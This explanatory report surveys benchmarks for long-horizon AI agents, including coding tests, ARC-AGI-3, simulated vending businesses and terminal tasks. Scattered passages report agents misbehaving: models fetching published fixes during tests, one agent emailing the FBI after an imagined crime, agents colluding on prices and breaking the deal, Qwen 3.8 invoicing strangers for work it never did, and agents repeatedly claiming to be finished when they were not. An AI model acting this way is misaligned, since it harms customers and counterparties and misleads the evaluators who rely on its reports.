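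GPT-5.5 also read the records of 526 failures and sorted them by cause. The submitted code did not work in 41.6% of them, and the agent ran out of time in 31.4%. Poor checking showed up in 99.6% of the failures, so better tests by the agent might have exposed the fault before it submitted its work.

The runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, but that figure is a poor measure of how much work the agents did. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Most of the rest was the record of earlier steps, which the harness sends again with every request. The median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in one harness and 4.8 million in another on the same tasks.

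FrontierSWE has 17 tasks in five languages, which Singh says are 20 hours long. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.1% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 74.4%. Singh doesn't define the percentage, so it may not be the share of projects finished. The gap was wider on LoLBench, where GLM-5.2 resolved at most 2% of the tasks in any harness and Opus 5 at least 10%.

### Extending the agent's own code

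A program that passes its tests can still be hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this by having agents repeatedly extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent gets its previous code and a new description of what the program should do, but no record of the earlier conversation. The descriptions cover only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent has to decide how to structure the code.

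In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. The second step adds two languages, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python directly into its search function has to rework that function in the second step and again in the fifth.

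None of the 15 models solved a problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. This count is strict because the tests from earlier steps still apply, so one early mistake can make the agent fail every later step. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the steps if only the new tests count, and 66.8% if only the tests of the main functions count.

Orlanski and colleagues also calculated two measures of code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

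mass = CC × √(lines of code)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function and goes up with every "if" and loop. Erosion is the mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose the invoicing agent writes four functions, each with 16 lines and a CC of 5. Each has a mass of 20, and erosion is zero. It then puts every currency rule into a fifth function with 100 lines and a CC of 16. That function has 160 of the total mass of 240, so erosion is 67%. All the tests might still pass, but the next engineer to add a currency would have to understand those 100 lines first.

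Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it got worse faster. The comparison is imperfect because the human developers weren't solving the same problems. Telling the agents to write clean code made their initial code better but didn't slow the deterioration, and it raised the cost per step by about 12%.

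Pass rates can fail to show these differences at all. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the main tests at almost the same rate (66.8% and 65.8%), but their average erosion was 49% and 76%. It's less clear that erosion causes later failures, because GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had the same strict pass rate (10.7%) with erosion of 51% and 76%. The measures are therefore better for estimating how much work a human team will inherit than for predicting whether the agent will pass the next test.

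### How old the scores are

| Test | Tasks | The agent starts from | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A project just before a bug fix | 95.0%, Claude Fable 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | A project just before a larger fix | 80.3%, Claude Mythos |
| RoadmapBench | 115 | The previous version of a project | 39.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| LoLBench | 100 | A very large system and a proposal | 14%, Claude Opus 5 |
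| MirrorCode | 25 programs | A program it can run but not read | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Mostly a specification or a program to copy | Under 30% |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | A skeleton or an existing project | 16.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| SlopCodeBench | 196 steps | Nothing, then its own code | 14.8% of steps, GPT-5.5 |

These figures come from the sources above, and all the models in the table came out before September 2026. The lower scores are therefore best read as a minimum for current models. Such scores can go out of date quickly, as SWE-bench Pro's headline score of 23.3% did in less than a year.

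The best evidence on newer models is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such products. Maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for each task, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files than those in version 1.1.

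| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On version 1.1, the six models score within eight points of each other. On version 2.0, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is almost 22 points, and SWE-2 falls from third place to last. We can't attribute the whole change to larger tasks, because Cognition also made the grading stricter and added new kinds of work. Still, a buyer who looked only at version 1.1 would have thought these models nearly interchangeable.

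### Faults to check for

A low score on a long test partly reflects how its designers chose the tasks. Feng and colleagues had Codex try about 1,000 candidate tasks and kept 20 that it found difficult. Orlanski and colleagues removed problems that a leading agent could solve in one go. Removing easier tasks makes a test useful for comparing strong models, but a score of "under 20%" then doesn't estimate how often an agent would succeed at ordinary long tasks.

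The opposite problem is contamination. The solutions to most of these tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training or may look them up during the test. Scale Labs built *SWE Atlas*, a group of tests, on SWE-bench Pro's projects, which it chose partly because their licences discourage companies from training on the code. According to a notice in *SWE Atlas*, Scale Labs still had to change the dataset in July 2026, because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to download the published fixes or search installed packages for them.

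Peng, Wu and colleagues cut off internet access, while Xu and colleagues removed later versions from the project's history and disguised the project's name. Neither measure helps if the model remembers the code, so Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the results, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

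Tests can also be too specific. Suppose the engineer's solution to the currency change contains a function called "convert_total" and a test calls it by name. An agent that does the same calculation in a function with another name would fail. The instructions can include the names, as RoadmapBench's do, but that reveals part of the design. Alternatively, the tests can check only what a user or another program can see. Peng, Wu and colleagues did this, then checked that their tests weren't too lax. They made deliberately wrong versions of each solution, for example by removing a feature or changing a required value, and wrote new tests to catch the ones that had passed the original tests.

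Small differences in score mean little on a benchmark with only 20 tasks. The best score on LongCLI-Bench, 16.7%, is 10 successful runs out of 60, and GPT-5.3-Codex's 15.0% is nine. Repeating each task reduces the uncertainty less than it might seem to, because runs on the same task are correlated. With five runs on each of SWE-Marathon's tasks, a pass rate of 30% would have a standard error of 4.6 points if all the runs were independent. The correlation raises it towards 10.2 points, the standard error with one run per task.

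A result may also hold for only one language or one kind of software. SWE-bench is all Python, and Orlanski and colleagues ran their tests only in Python to save money, although the problems suit any language. MirrorCode's leaderboard uses two languages for each program, usually Go, which is popular, and Ada, which is much rarer. In RoadmapBench, Opus 4.7 resolved 11 of the 36 machine learning and data tasks, which were all in Python, and 9 of the 14 user interface tasks, which were all in Go or Rust. Models have probably seen more Python than any other language, so the type of project seems to have mattered more here than familiarity with the language.

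### Choosing a design for the currency change

Each design suits a different kind of work:

- Building from nothing, as in MirrorCode, suits a company that wants to replace a whole program whose behaviour it can observe.
- Upgrading, as in RoadmapBench, suits a team whose engineers will write a detailed specification before the agent starts.
- Extending, as in LoLBench, suits a team that will hand over a goal and a rough design for a system that already exists.
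- Maintaining, as in SlopCodeBench, ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, suits a team that will have the agent work on the same code for months.

The currency change is an extension. LoLBench's instructions are the most similar to the ones the team would give, but nearly half of its tasks involve compilers and programming languages. RoadmapBench is closer in subject, with 25 tasks on libraries that check data or move it between programs and databases. Opus 4.7 resolved only eight of them, even with detailed specifications. Neither result justifies letting a newer model work on the invoicing system unsupervised, but both suggest that the team should test its finalists with and without a written specification. If the specification raises the pass rate as much as it did in LoLBench, having an engineer spend a day writing one may help more than switching to a better model.

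The team can make its own test from the company's history, and because the code is private, this avoids contamination. Suppose the company added a second tax rate two years ago, which also required changes from the database to the web page. The team would restore the code to the day before that work began, remove the later history and give the agent the original request. It would keep the old tests as pass-to-pass tests and write new ones for the behavior that customers and other programs can see, grouped by the four stages. An engineer should check that the company's real solution passes all the tests.

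Feng and colleagues spent an average of 40 hours creating each task, including its reference solution, environment and tests. A past change already comes with a solution and some tests, so building a task from one should take less time. The team could then add a second job, such as a yearly summary that splits the tax by rate, and have the agent do it twice, once on its own code and once on the engineers' version, as in ChainSWE.

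## Games and simulated businesses as long tests

Games test exploration, which the coding tests mostly leave out. An agent that works on a codebase can open any file to see how the program behaves. The invoicing agent, for example, can find the monthly report that nobody mentioned by searching the code for invoice totals. In many games, the agent has nothing to read, so it has to try something, watch what changes and work out the rules, and sometimes the goal as well.

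Games also suit testers because they can require many decisions that depend on one another, and a mistake may do no visible harm until much later. *TextAtari* (2025), which turns classic Atari video games into text, has tasks of up to 100,000 steps. The score rarely needs a judge, because the program that runs the game also counts the money or the levels. Testers can also change one feature and keep the rest almost the same, which is difficult with real software. For example, *DiG-bench* (2026) imitates five visual puzzle games in short strings of text to test how much of the difficulty comes from the pictures.

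### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep doing a simple job for a long time by having it run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for suppliers, orders by email and sets the prices. A second agent fills the machine and collects the cash in place of a person. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the weather and the variety of products.

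A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes. The score is net worth, which is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person who didn't know the task played for five hours.

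| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average but made money in only three of its five runs. In the worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476, its starting money minus 12 daily fees. Net worth understates how bad this run was because the limit is on messages, not days, so an agent that gives up early may pay few fees and keep most of its money. GPT-4o mini sold more than the person did but charged too little, which the number of sales alone would not show.

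Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less from run to run than the models did. Their evidence is weak because they had only one participant, who thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely no matter how many times they played.

### Why the runs collapsed

Most of the collapses began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and the second agent reported errors because the goods would not arrive until later that day. The agent only had to wait, but it usually tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

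The models then reacted differently. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, which the simulation doesn't allow. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. An o3-mini agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and set shorter and shorter deadlines, down to one second. Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent started selling again after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed that an email about its delivery was newer than its failed attempt to fill the machine.

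Running out of memory, which makes the oldest messages disappear, doesn't seem to be the main reason agents fail. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day when memory filled up with the average day when sales stopped for nine models, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

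These results are evidence against a simple memory limit, but nine averages can't establish much more. The content of the history may still matter, because after the first wrong conclusion it fills with messages about a failed business, which the model rereads before every action. The team could test this with the context reset described earlier, clearing the conversation but keeping the state of the business.

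### Later simulations and simple baselines

*Vending-Bench 2* makes the job harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year.

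In another version, several agents run competing vending machines. Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 had a higher average balance, $11,182, than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. The agents emailed one another to agree on prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Scores in this version depend on the rivals, so they aren't comparable with scores from a version where one agent runs the only machine.

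Simulated businesses have become more common since 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) lists others built around an online store, a supermarket and a group of shops that share a warehouse. It says that final results "reveal little about why agents succeed or fail". Some of the newer tests trace profits and losses to particular actions.

CEO-Bench, from researchers at Princeton, shows why these tests need a simple baseline. The agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients, but can't directly see how satisfied the customers are. Only three models finished with more money than they started with (The Decoder, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, June 2026). A fixed set of simple rules, with no AI, did better than nearly all the models. Without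 that comparison, a reader might take a company's survival as a sign of good management.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration most directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes 135 small games that come with no rules and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Random play must not solve any level after the first more than once in 10,000 attempts.

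The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each completed level, it is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as this median gets 25%. The harness stops a model at five times the median, which would earn it 4%. The level score can't go above 115%. Later levels count for more, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

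Because of the square and the weights, the score is not the share of levels solved. If every game had six levels, a model that finished only the first level of each, using twice as many actions as a human, would score 1.2%. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it rarely did that well.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July 2026, and by November three companies had models above 97%. The figures below for October and November come mostly from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness adds the retained reasoning and compaction described earlier.

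| Model | Release | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The results list doesn't include the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was probably the provider's, since the other models got their high scores with provider harnesses. With those harnesses, the test is saturated for these models, though it still separates them from weaker ones such as Grok 4.7 (10.05%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.81%). With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 overtakes GPT-6.2 Astra.

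### What "humans score 100%" means

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize contrasted a human score of 100% with 0.26% for the leading AI (*ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event*, 2026). Ordinary people do not finish every game, however. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public, at least two people finished each game, but success varied from 10 out of 10 players on one public game to 2 out of 14 on another. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

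The human baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so a model that scores 100% does better than a typical participant. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, with the provider's harness, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

The benchmark counts only moves in the game, which favours a model that can calculate before it moves. In a separate setup where Astra could run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added programs to handle fights and moving guards, whereas the human players had no such tools.

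### Harnesses and walkthroughs

Critics often suspect that game results are due to the harness rather than the model. The foundation's experiment gives them some support. The foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. That seems a little too strong, since neither of these games was among the three and the harness did transfer to one of them.

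OpenAI made the opposite complaint, that the official setup held its model back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had passed the first level. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Eight of 11 people had finished the same game. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about its format are not acceptable, but general settings open to every customer are (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

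A model may also already know the solution. ARC Prize showed that a program can get 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, and it doesn't accept public scores as evidence of progress. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a public score of about 99% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They also reran the weaker games with the second model and kept the better result, which can only raise a score.

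Private games prevent a model from replaying a solution, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used those benchmarks' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. Nobody outside the companies can rule out similar training for ARC-AGI-3.

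### Discovering hidden rules

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents discover rules in three partly hidden environments. In the first, the agent walks around a grid with five kinds of letter and must find out what each one does. For example, letter A gives two points if the total number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise takes one away. In the second, the agent enters pairs of letter sequences and infers the five rules that transform them. In the third, it crosses invented organisms with three sets of genes to work out how they inherit traits. At the end, the agent describes the rules, and DeepSeek-R1 grades the description.

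In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5. Standard runs used more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls on average, and the heaviest used more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls. People scored much higher than the models, according to the team's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Some agents stopped too soon. When Qwen3 could choose how long to explore the letter sequences, its tool calls fell from 99 to 25 and its score fell by 6.44 points. But forcing an agent to continue didn't reliably help, as GLM-4.5 scored 7.30 out of 100 on the grid with up to 125 steps and 6.56 with up to 150.

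To find out whether length or difficulty was to blame, Luo and colleagues varied the number of letters on the grid from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore without a limit. The score is the percentage of rules the model identified. The last column shows the average number of rules found, which is the score multiplied by the total number of rules.

| Hidden rules | Score | Rules found per run |
|---|---|---|
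| 1 | 34.4 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 0.28 |

The last column shows that the agent found about the same number of rules however many there were, so nearly all of the fall in the score comes from dividing by a larger number. Luo and colleagues conclude from the steep fall that the length of the task is probably the main obstacle, but the agent may instead have settled for one rule and stopped looking, or some letters may have been too hard for it. Its tool calls did not double between one rule and five, so it spent far less effort on each rule. It also failed to find a single rule in about two-thirds of runs, which is hard to explain by length.

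### From games to real businesses

Buyers most need to know whether skill in a game carries over to work. ARC Prize cautions that the games in its own benchmark have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. To measure whether skill carries over, researchers would have to give the same models a game and real work, then check whether the game score predicts performance on the work better than a general index does. A correlation between the two scores would not be enough, because newer models tend to do better at both.

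Trials with real money provide indirect evidence. In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, a worse result than leaving the money unspent.

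Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher trial. Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, agents had similarly let days pass without ordering or selling anything.

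Neither trial measures the carry-over. Most people would also fail to make a profit in three days, and neither comparison included people. The simulation also guarantees some demand for drinks and snacks, while a real business has to find customers. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average in the simulation, but far stronger models lost money outside it. A profit in a simulated business is therefore poor evidence that an agent could run a real one. For the invoicing team, a good game score is at most a reason to add a model to the shortlist.

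### Judging a claim that a model finished a game

Finishing a long game may not be strong evidence of long-term planning. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a role-playing game in which the player explores a region, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of opponents. The game takes a person dozens of hours. The same model scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, and OpenAI attributes much of that low score to the harness. Another possible reason is that the ARC-AGI-3 games were new, while *FireRed* came out in 2004 and has many walkthroughs online.

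To judge a claim like this, a reader should find out the following:

1. **The tools supplied.** A model that sees only the screen has to work out where it is. A harness can instead read the player's position from the game's memory, draw a map of explored areas or calculate routes. With a route finder, the model no longer has to solve the mazes itself.
2. **The human hints.** Instructions from someone who knows the game may contain the solution to its hardest parts. The same goes for changes to the harness during the run, if the developer makes them because the model is stuck. The best check is to run the final harness, unchanged, on a game that its developer has never seen.
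3. **What the model already knew.** A tester can ask the model, without the game, what comes after a given town. If it knows, the run tests whether it can carry out a plan more than whether it can explore. Changing the map and the names would make the test harder to pass from memory.
4. **The number of runs.** The count should include the runs that someone abandoned. If a model succeeds in all n of its runs, the lowest success rate that is still plausible is about 0.05^(1/n). That is 5% after one run, 55% after five and 74% after ten.
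5. **The steps compared with a human player.** The comparison should use people who are new to the game, count the same kinds of action and say how many of them gave up. If the model could return to a saved position after each mistake, the human players should have had that option too.

Knowing only that a model beat *FireRed* tells us that the model, with some harness, can finish the game at least once, but it leaves all of these questions open. Finishing a long game is still an achievement, because a model stuck in a loop, as the vending agents were, would never have done it.

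## Multi-step tasks in terminals, offices and computer networks

Professional work usually ends with something that another person has to accept, such as a repaired program or a set of accounts. Tests that imitate whole tasks of this kind give the agent the same starting point as a professional and check what it delivers.

### Building a test from a piece of work

Suppose the company with the invoicing software also wants to know whether an agent could do its month-end accounts. A test author could build the task in four steps:

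1. Recreate the workplace. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, holds last month's invoices, the bank statement and the accounting software. It should include the usual mess, such as a payment that someone entered twice.
2. Have an accountant do the job and keep the result. This reference solution shows that the supplied files are enough to complete the task.
3. Write checks that the agent can't see. Some compare its totals with the accountant's. Others run its spreadsheet on a different month, so that typing in the right totals doesn't help.
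4. Run the checks on the accountant's result, which should get full marks, and on the untouched starting files, which should get almost none.

The reference solution can also show how high a score is realistic. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a business's records, an existing codebase and access to a client who knows the requirements, and requires it to build a customer-service agent within limits on running costs. The researchers then test the new agent on simulated customers. Across 53 tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 23.9% of the simulations. The experts' reference solution passed 82.2%, so the realistic maximum is well below 100%.

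### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) applies a similar method to 46 tasks in which the agent works by typing commands. One task is to repair a program that finds heatwaves in climate data, and another is to reproduce a published experiment. The researchers typically built a complete project and then broke it. The agent can see a few simple checks, but most of the score comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields or rotated images.

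They drafted 120 tasks and kept 46, adjusting the difficulty by repeatedly running DeepSeek V4 Pro on them for 90 minutes at a time. The low scores are therefore partly a result of the design, as with LongCLI-Bench.

At the end of a run, a program gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1. The reward for the whole task is the weighted average

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of the subtask. The weights are equal unless the task's author gives the final goal more. Some subtasks are all or nothing, such as whether a service responds. Others earn a score for coming close to a target or for the share of games won. A task counts as passed if R is at least 0.95.

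In the currency change, an agent that finishes the schema and the storage code, gets half of the interface right and never starts on the client would earn 2.5/4, or 0.625. If the client counted double, the same work would earn 2.5/5, or 0.5. The reward therefore depends partly on how important the author thinks each part is.

Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on every task. The runs averaged 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens and $10.79. Grok 4.5 passed the most tasks, 13 (28.3%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 with seven each (15.2%). The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so Grok's lead could be due to chance. The rewards of all 782 runs were distributed as follows.

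| Reward | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more (passed) | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 90 | 11.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| Under 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

The two middle rows make up 62.8% of the runs. Pass/fail grading would count all of these runs as failures, like the runs that achieved almost nothing.

Partial credit clearly helps compare models on a test this hard, because ten of the 17 models completed no task perfectly and a strict pass rate can't rank those ten. But Li and colleagues also use it to separate models that passed one task each, whose average rewards ranged from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2. If rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.3 across tasks, an average over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance.

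Partial credit is less useful to a company that needs the work done. For example, a half-finished currency change that stops invoices from loading is worse than no change. More than half of the 491 runs in the middle rows also earned a reward below 0.5, so most were not close to finishing.

### When partial credit stops helping

Partial credit for falling short of a standard can't separate models that all meet it. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) showed this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by rescoring published runs on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The official score divides the ten best models into three groups. When the researchers scored each run only on whether it matched the median human contestant, all ten tied. Giving partial credit below the median left them tied, but giving credit for beating it restored the three groups.

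They also found that many tests measure a useful quantity, such as running time, but record only whether it meets a threshold. This is true of 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose ten best agents are statistically tied. In one of these tasks, every run by three tied models passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the calculation 10.9 times faster and the other two made it 1.3 times faster. Test authors who keep these measurements can still tell models apart when they all pass.

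### What the 90-minute limit did

Li and colleagues conclude that agents often take correct steps but can't turn them into a finished result. However, their runs had a 90-minute limit and lasted 88.9 minutes on average. Without Hy3, a Tencent model whose runs took 176 minutes despite the limit, the average is still about 83 minutes. The researchers sorted 660 unsuccessful runs by how they ended, and 518 (79%) had run out of time.

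Most of those runs would not have passed with a few more minutes, because their average reward was only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. Finding out what a much longer limit would do required testing one.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) doubled the time limit to three hours, ran the checks every 30 minutes and added 31 tasks to the original 46. GPT-6 Astra did best of the 15 models, passing 48.1%. Of all the passes, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second, so the original 90-minute limit would have missed between 21% and 42% of them.

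Short time limits hurt slow models most. Tencent's hy4 takes 141 seconds per step, about six times as long as MiniMax M3. It needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to pass a task (a median of 58 versus 68), but with a one-hour limit it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. The lead researchers work at Tencent, so it helps that they also compared the models at equal numbers of steps. GPT-6 Astra was clearly first in that comparison too.

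The longer time limit doesn't explain all of the improvement since July. On the 46 original tasks and one similar new one, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a reward of 0.53 after one hour in October, while the best average in July was 0.51 after 90 minutes. Other changes could have caused this gain. The team had repaired faulty tasks and fixed defects that kept some tasks from producing any reward. The October harness also checked each agent's claim to be finished and sent the agent back to work if the checks failed. In July, 124 runs had ended because the agent stopped too soon.

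Two more hours raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average only from 0.53 to 0.58, which suggests that time was not its main obstacle. On 24 of the 77 tasks, every model failed. Half of those 24 tasks required the agent to find and repair faults in an existing analysis, and on eight of these repair tasks no model's reward exceeded 0.2.

The new harness also makes the agents look more independent than they are. GPT-6 Astra first declared itself finished after a median of seven minutes. On tasks it never passed, it declared itself finished 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of claims to be finished came in runs that never passed. The October scores are therefore closer to what an agent would get with a patient reviewer than to what it would get working alone.

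The headline score also depends on the mix of tasks. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent has to rebuild a scientific or engineering program from examples of its output. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of these but only 13 of the other 47, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on those 47 is more relevant to a team that mostly wants repairs.

### A simulated client

Real clients comment on a first version and ask for changes. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate this feedback. Its 138 tasks are grouped into 32 scenarios, each a sequence of up to five tasks that build on one another. In one scenario, the agent writes a version of the board game Gomoku and keeps adding features to it. Twenty specialists created the tasks, and a separate panel of four had to approve each one unanimously.

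If a result meets less than 60% of the criteria, the simulated client, Claude Sonnet 4, gives the agent feedback on which criteria it missed and why, and the agent tries again. Programs grade results that are plainly right or wrong. For games and web pages, Sonnet 4 judges the code and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges screenshots and recordings. On 50 tasks, the model judges agreed almost completely with human experts (κ = 0.93).

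Among models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 had the best average score, 56.5%. Its pass rate was 28.1% with one round of feedback and 53.1% with two, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. This feedback is unusually helpful because it comes from the same criteria as the grade, whereas a real client might say only that the invoice page looks wrong. The improvement is therefore an optimistic estimate of what an agent would gain from a real client's comments.

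The models' average times ranged from 0.3 to 1.4 hours, although the researchers describe the scenarios as taking hours. The choice of harness changed which model scored highest. On ten of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the researchers' harness and 71.3% in Anthropic's. GPT-5.2's best score in the three harnesses the researchers tried was 58.7%.

### Office and freelance work

Two tests from October 2025 gave almost opposite results for that year's models. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gave agents complete freelance projects, and the best agent did 2.5% of them at least as well as the original freelancer.

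People judged the work in both tests, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as the kind that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own 240 projects include architecture, product design and game development. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and some projects took more than 100. Both results are over a year old, so they are poor guides to current models.

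The Remote Labor Index is more useful today for its method. Evaluators read the client's brief, opened the files and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. This is a good reason not to rely on subtask scores alone when quality is partly a matter of taste.

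Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. Because almost every project failed, this is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. High agreement on a set in which about half the work is acceptable would be more convincing.

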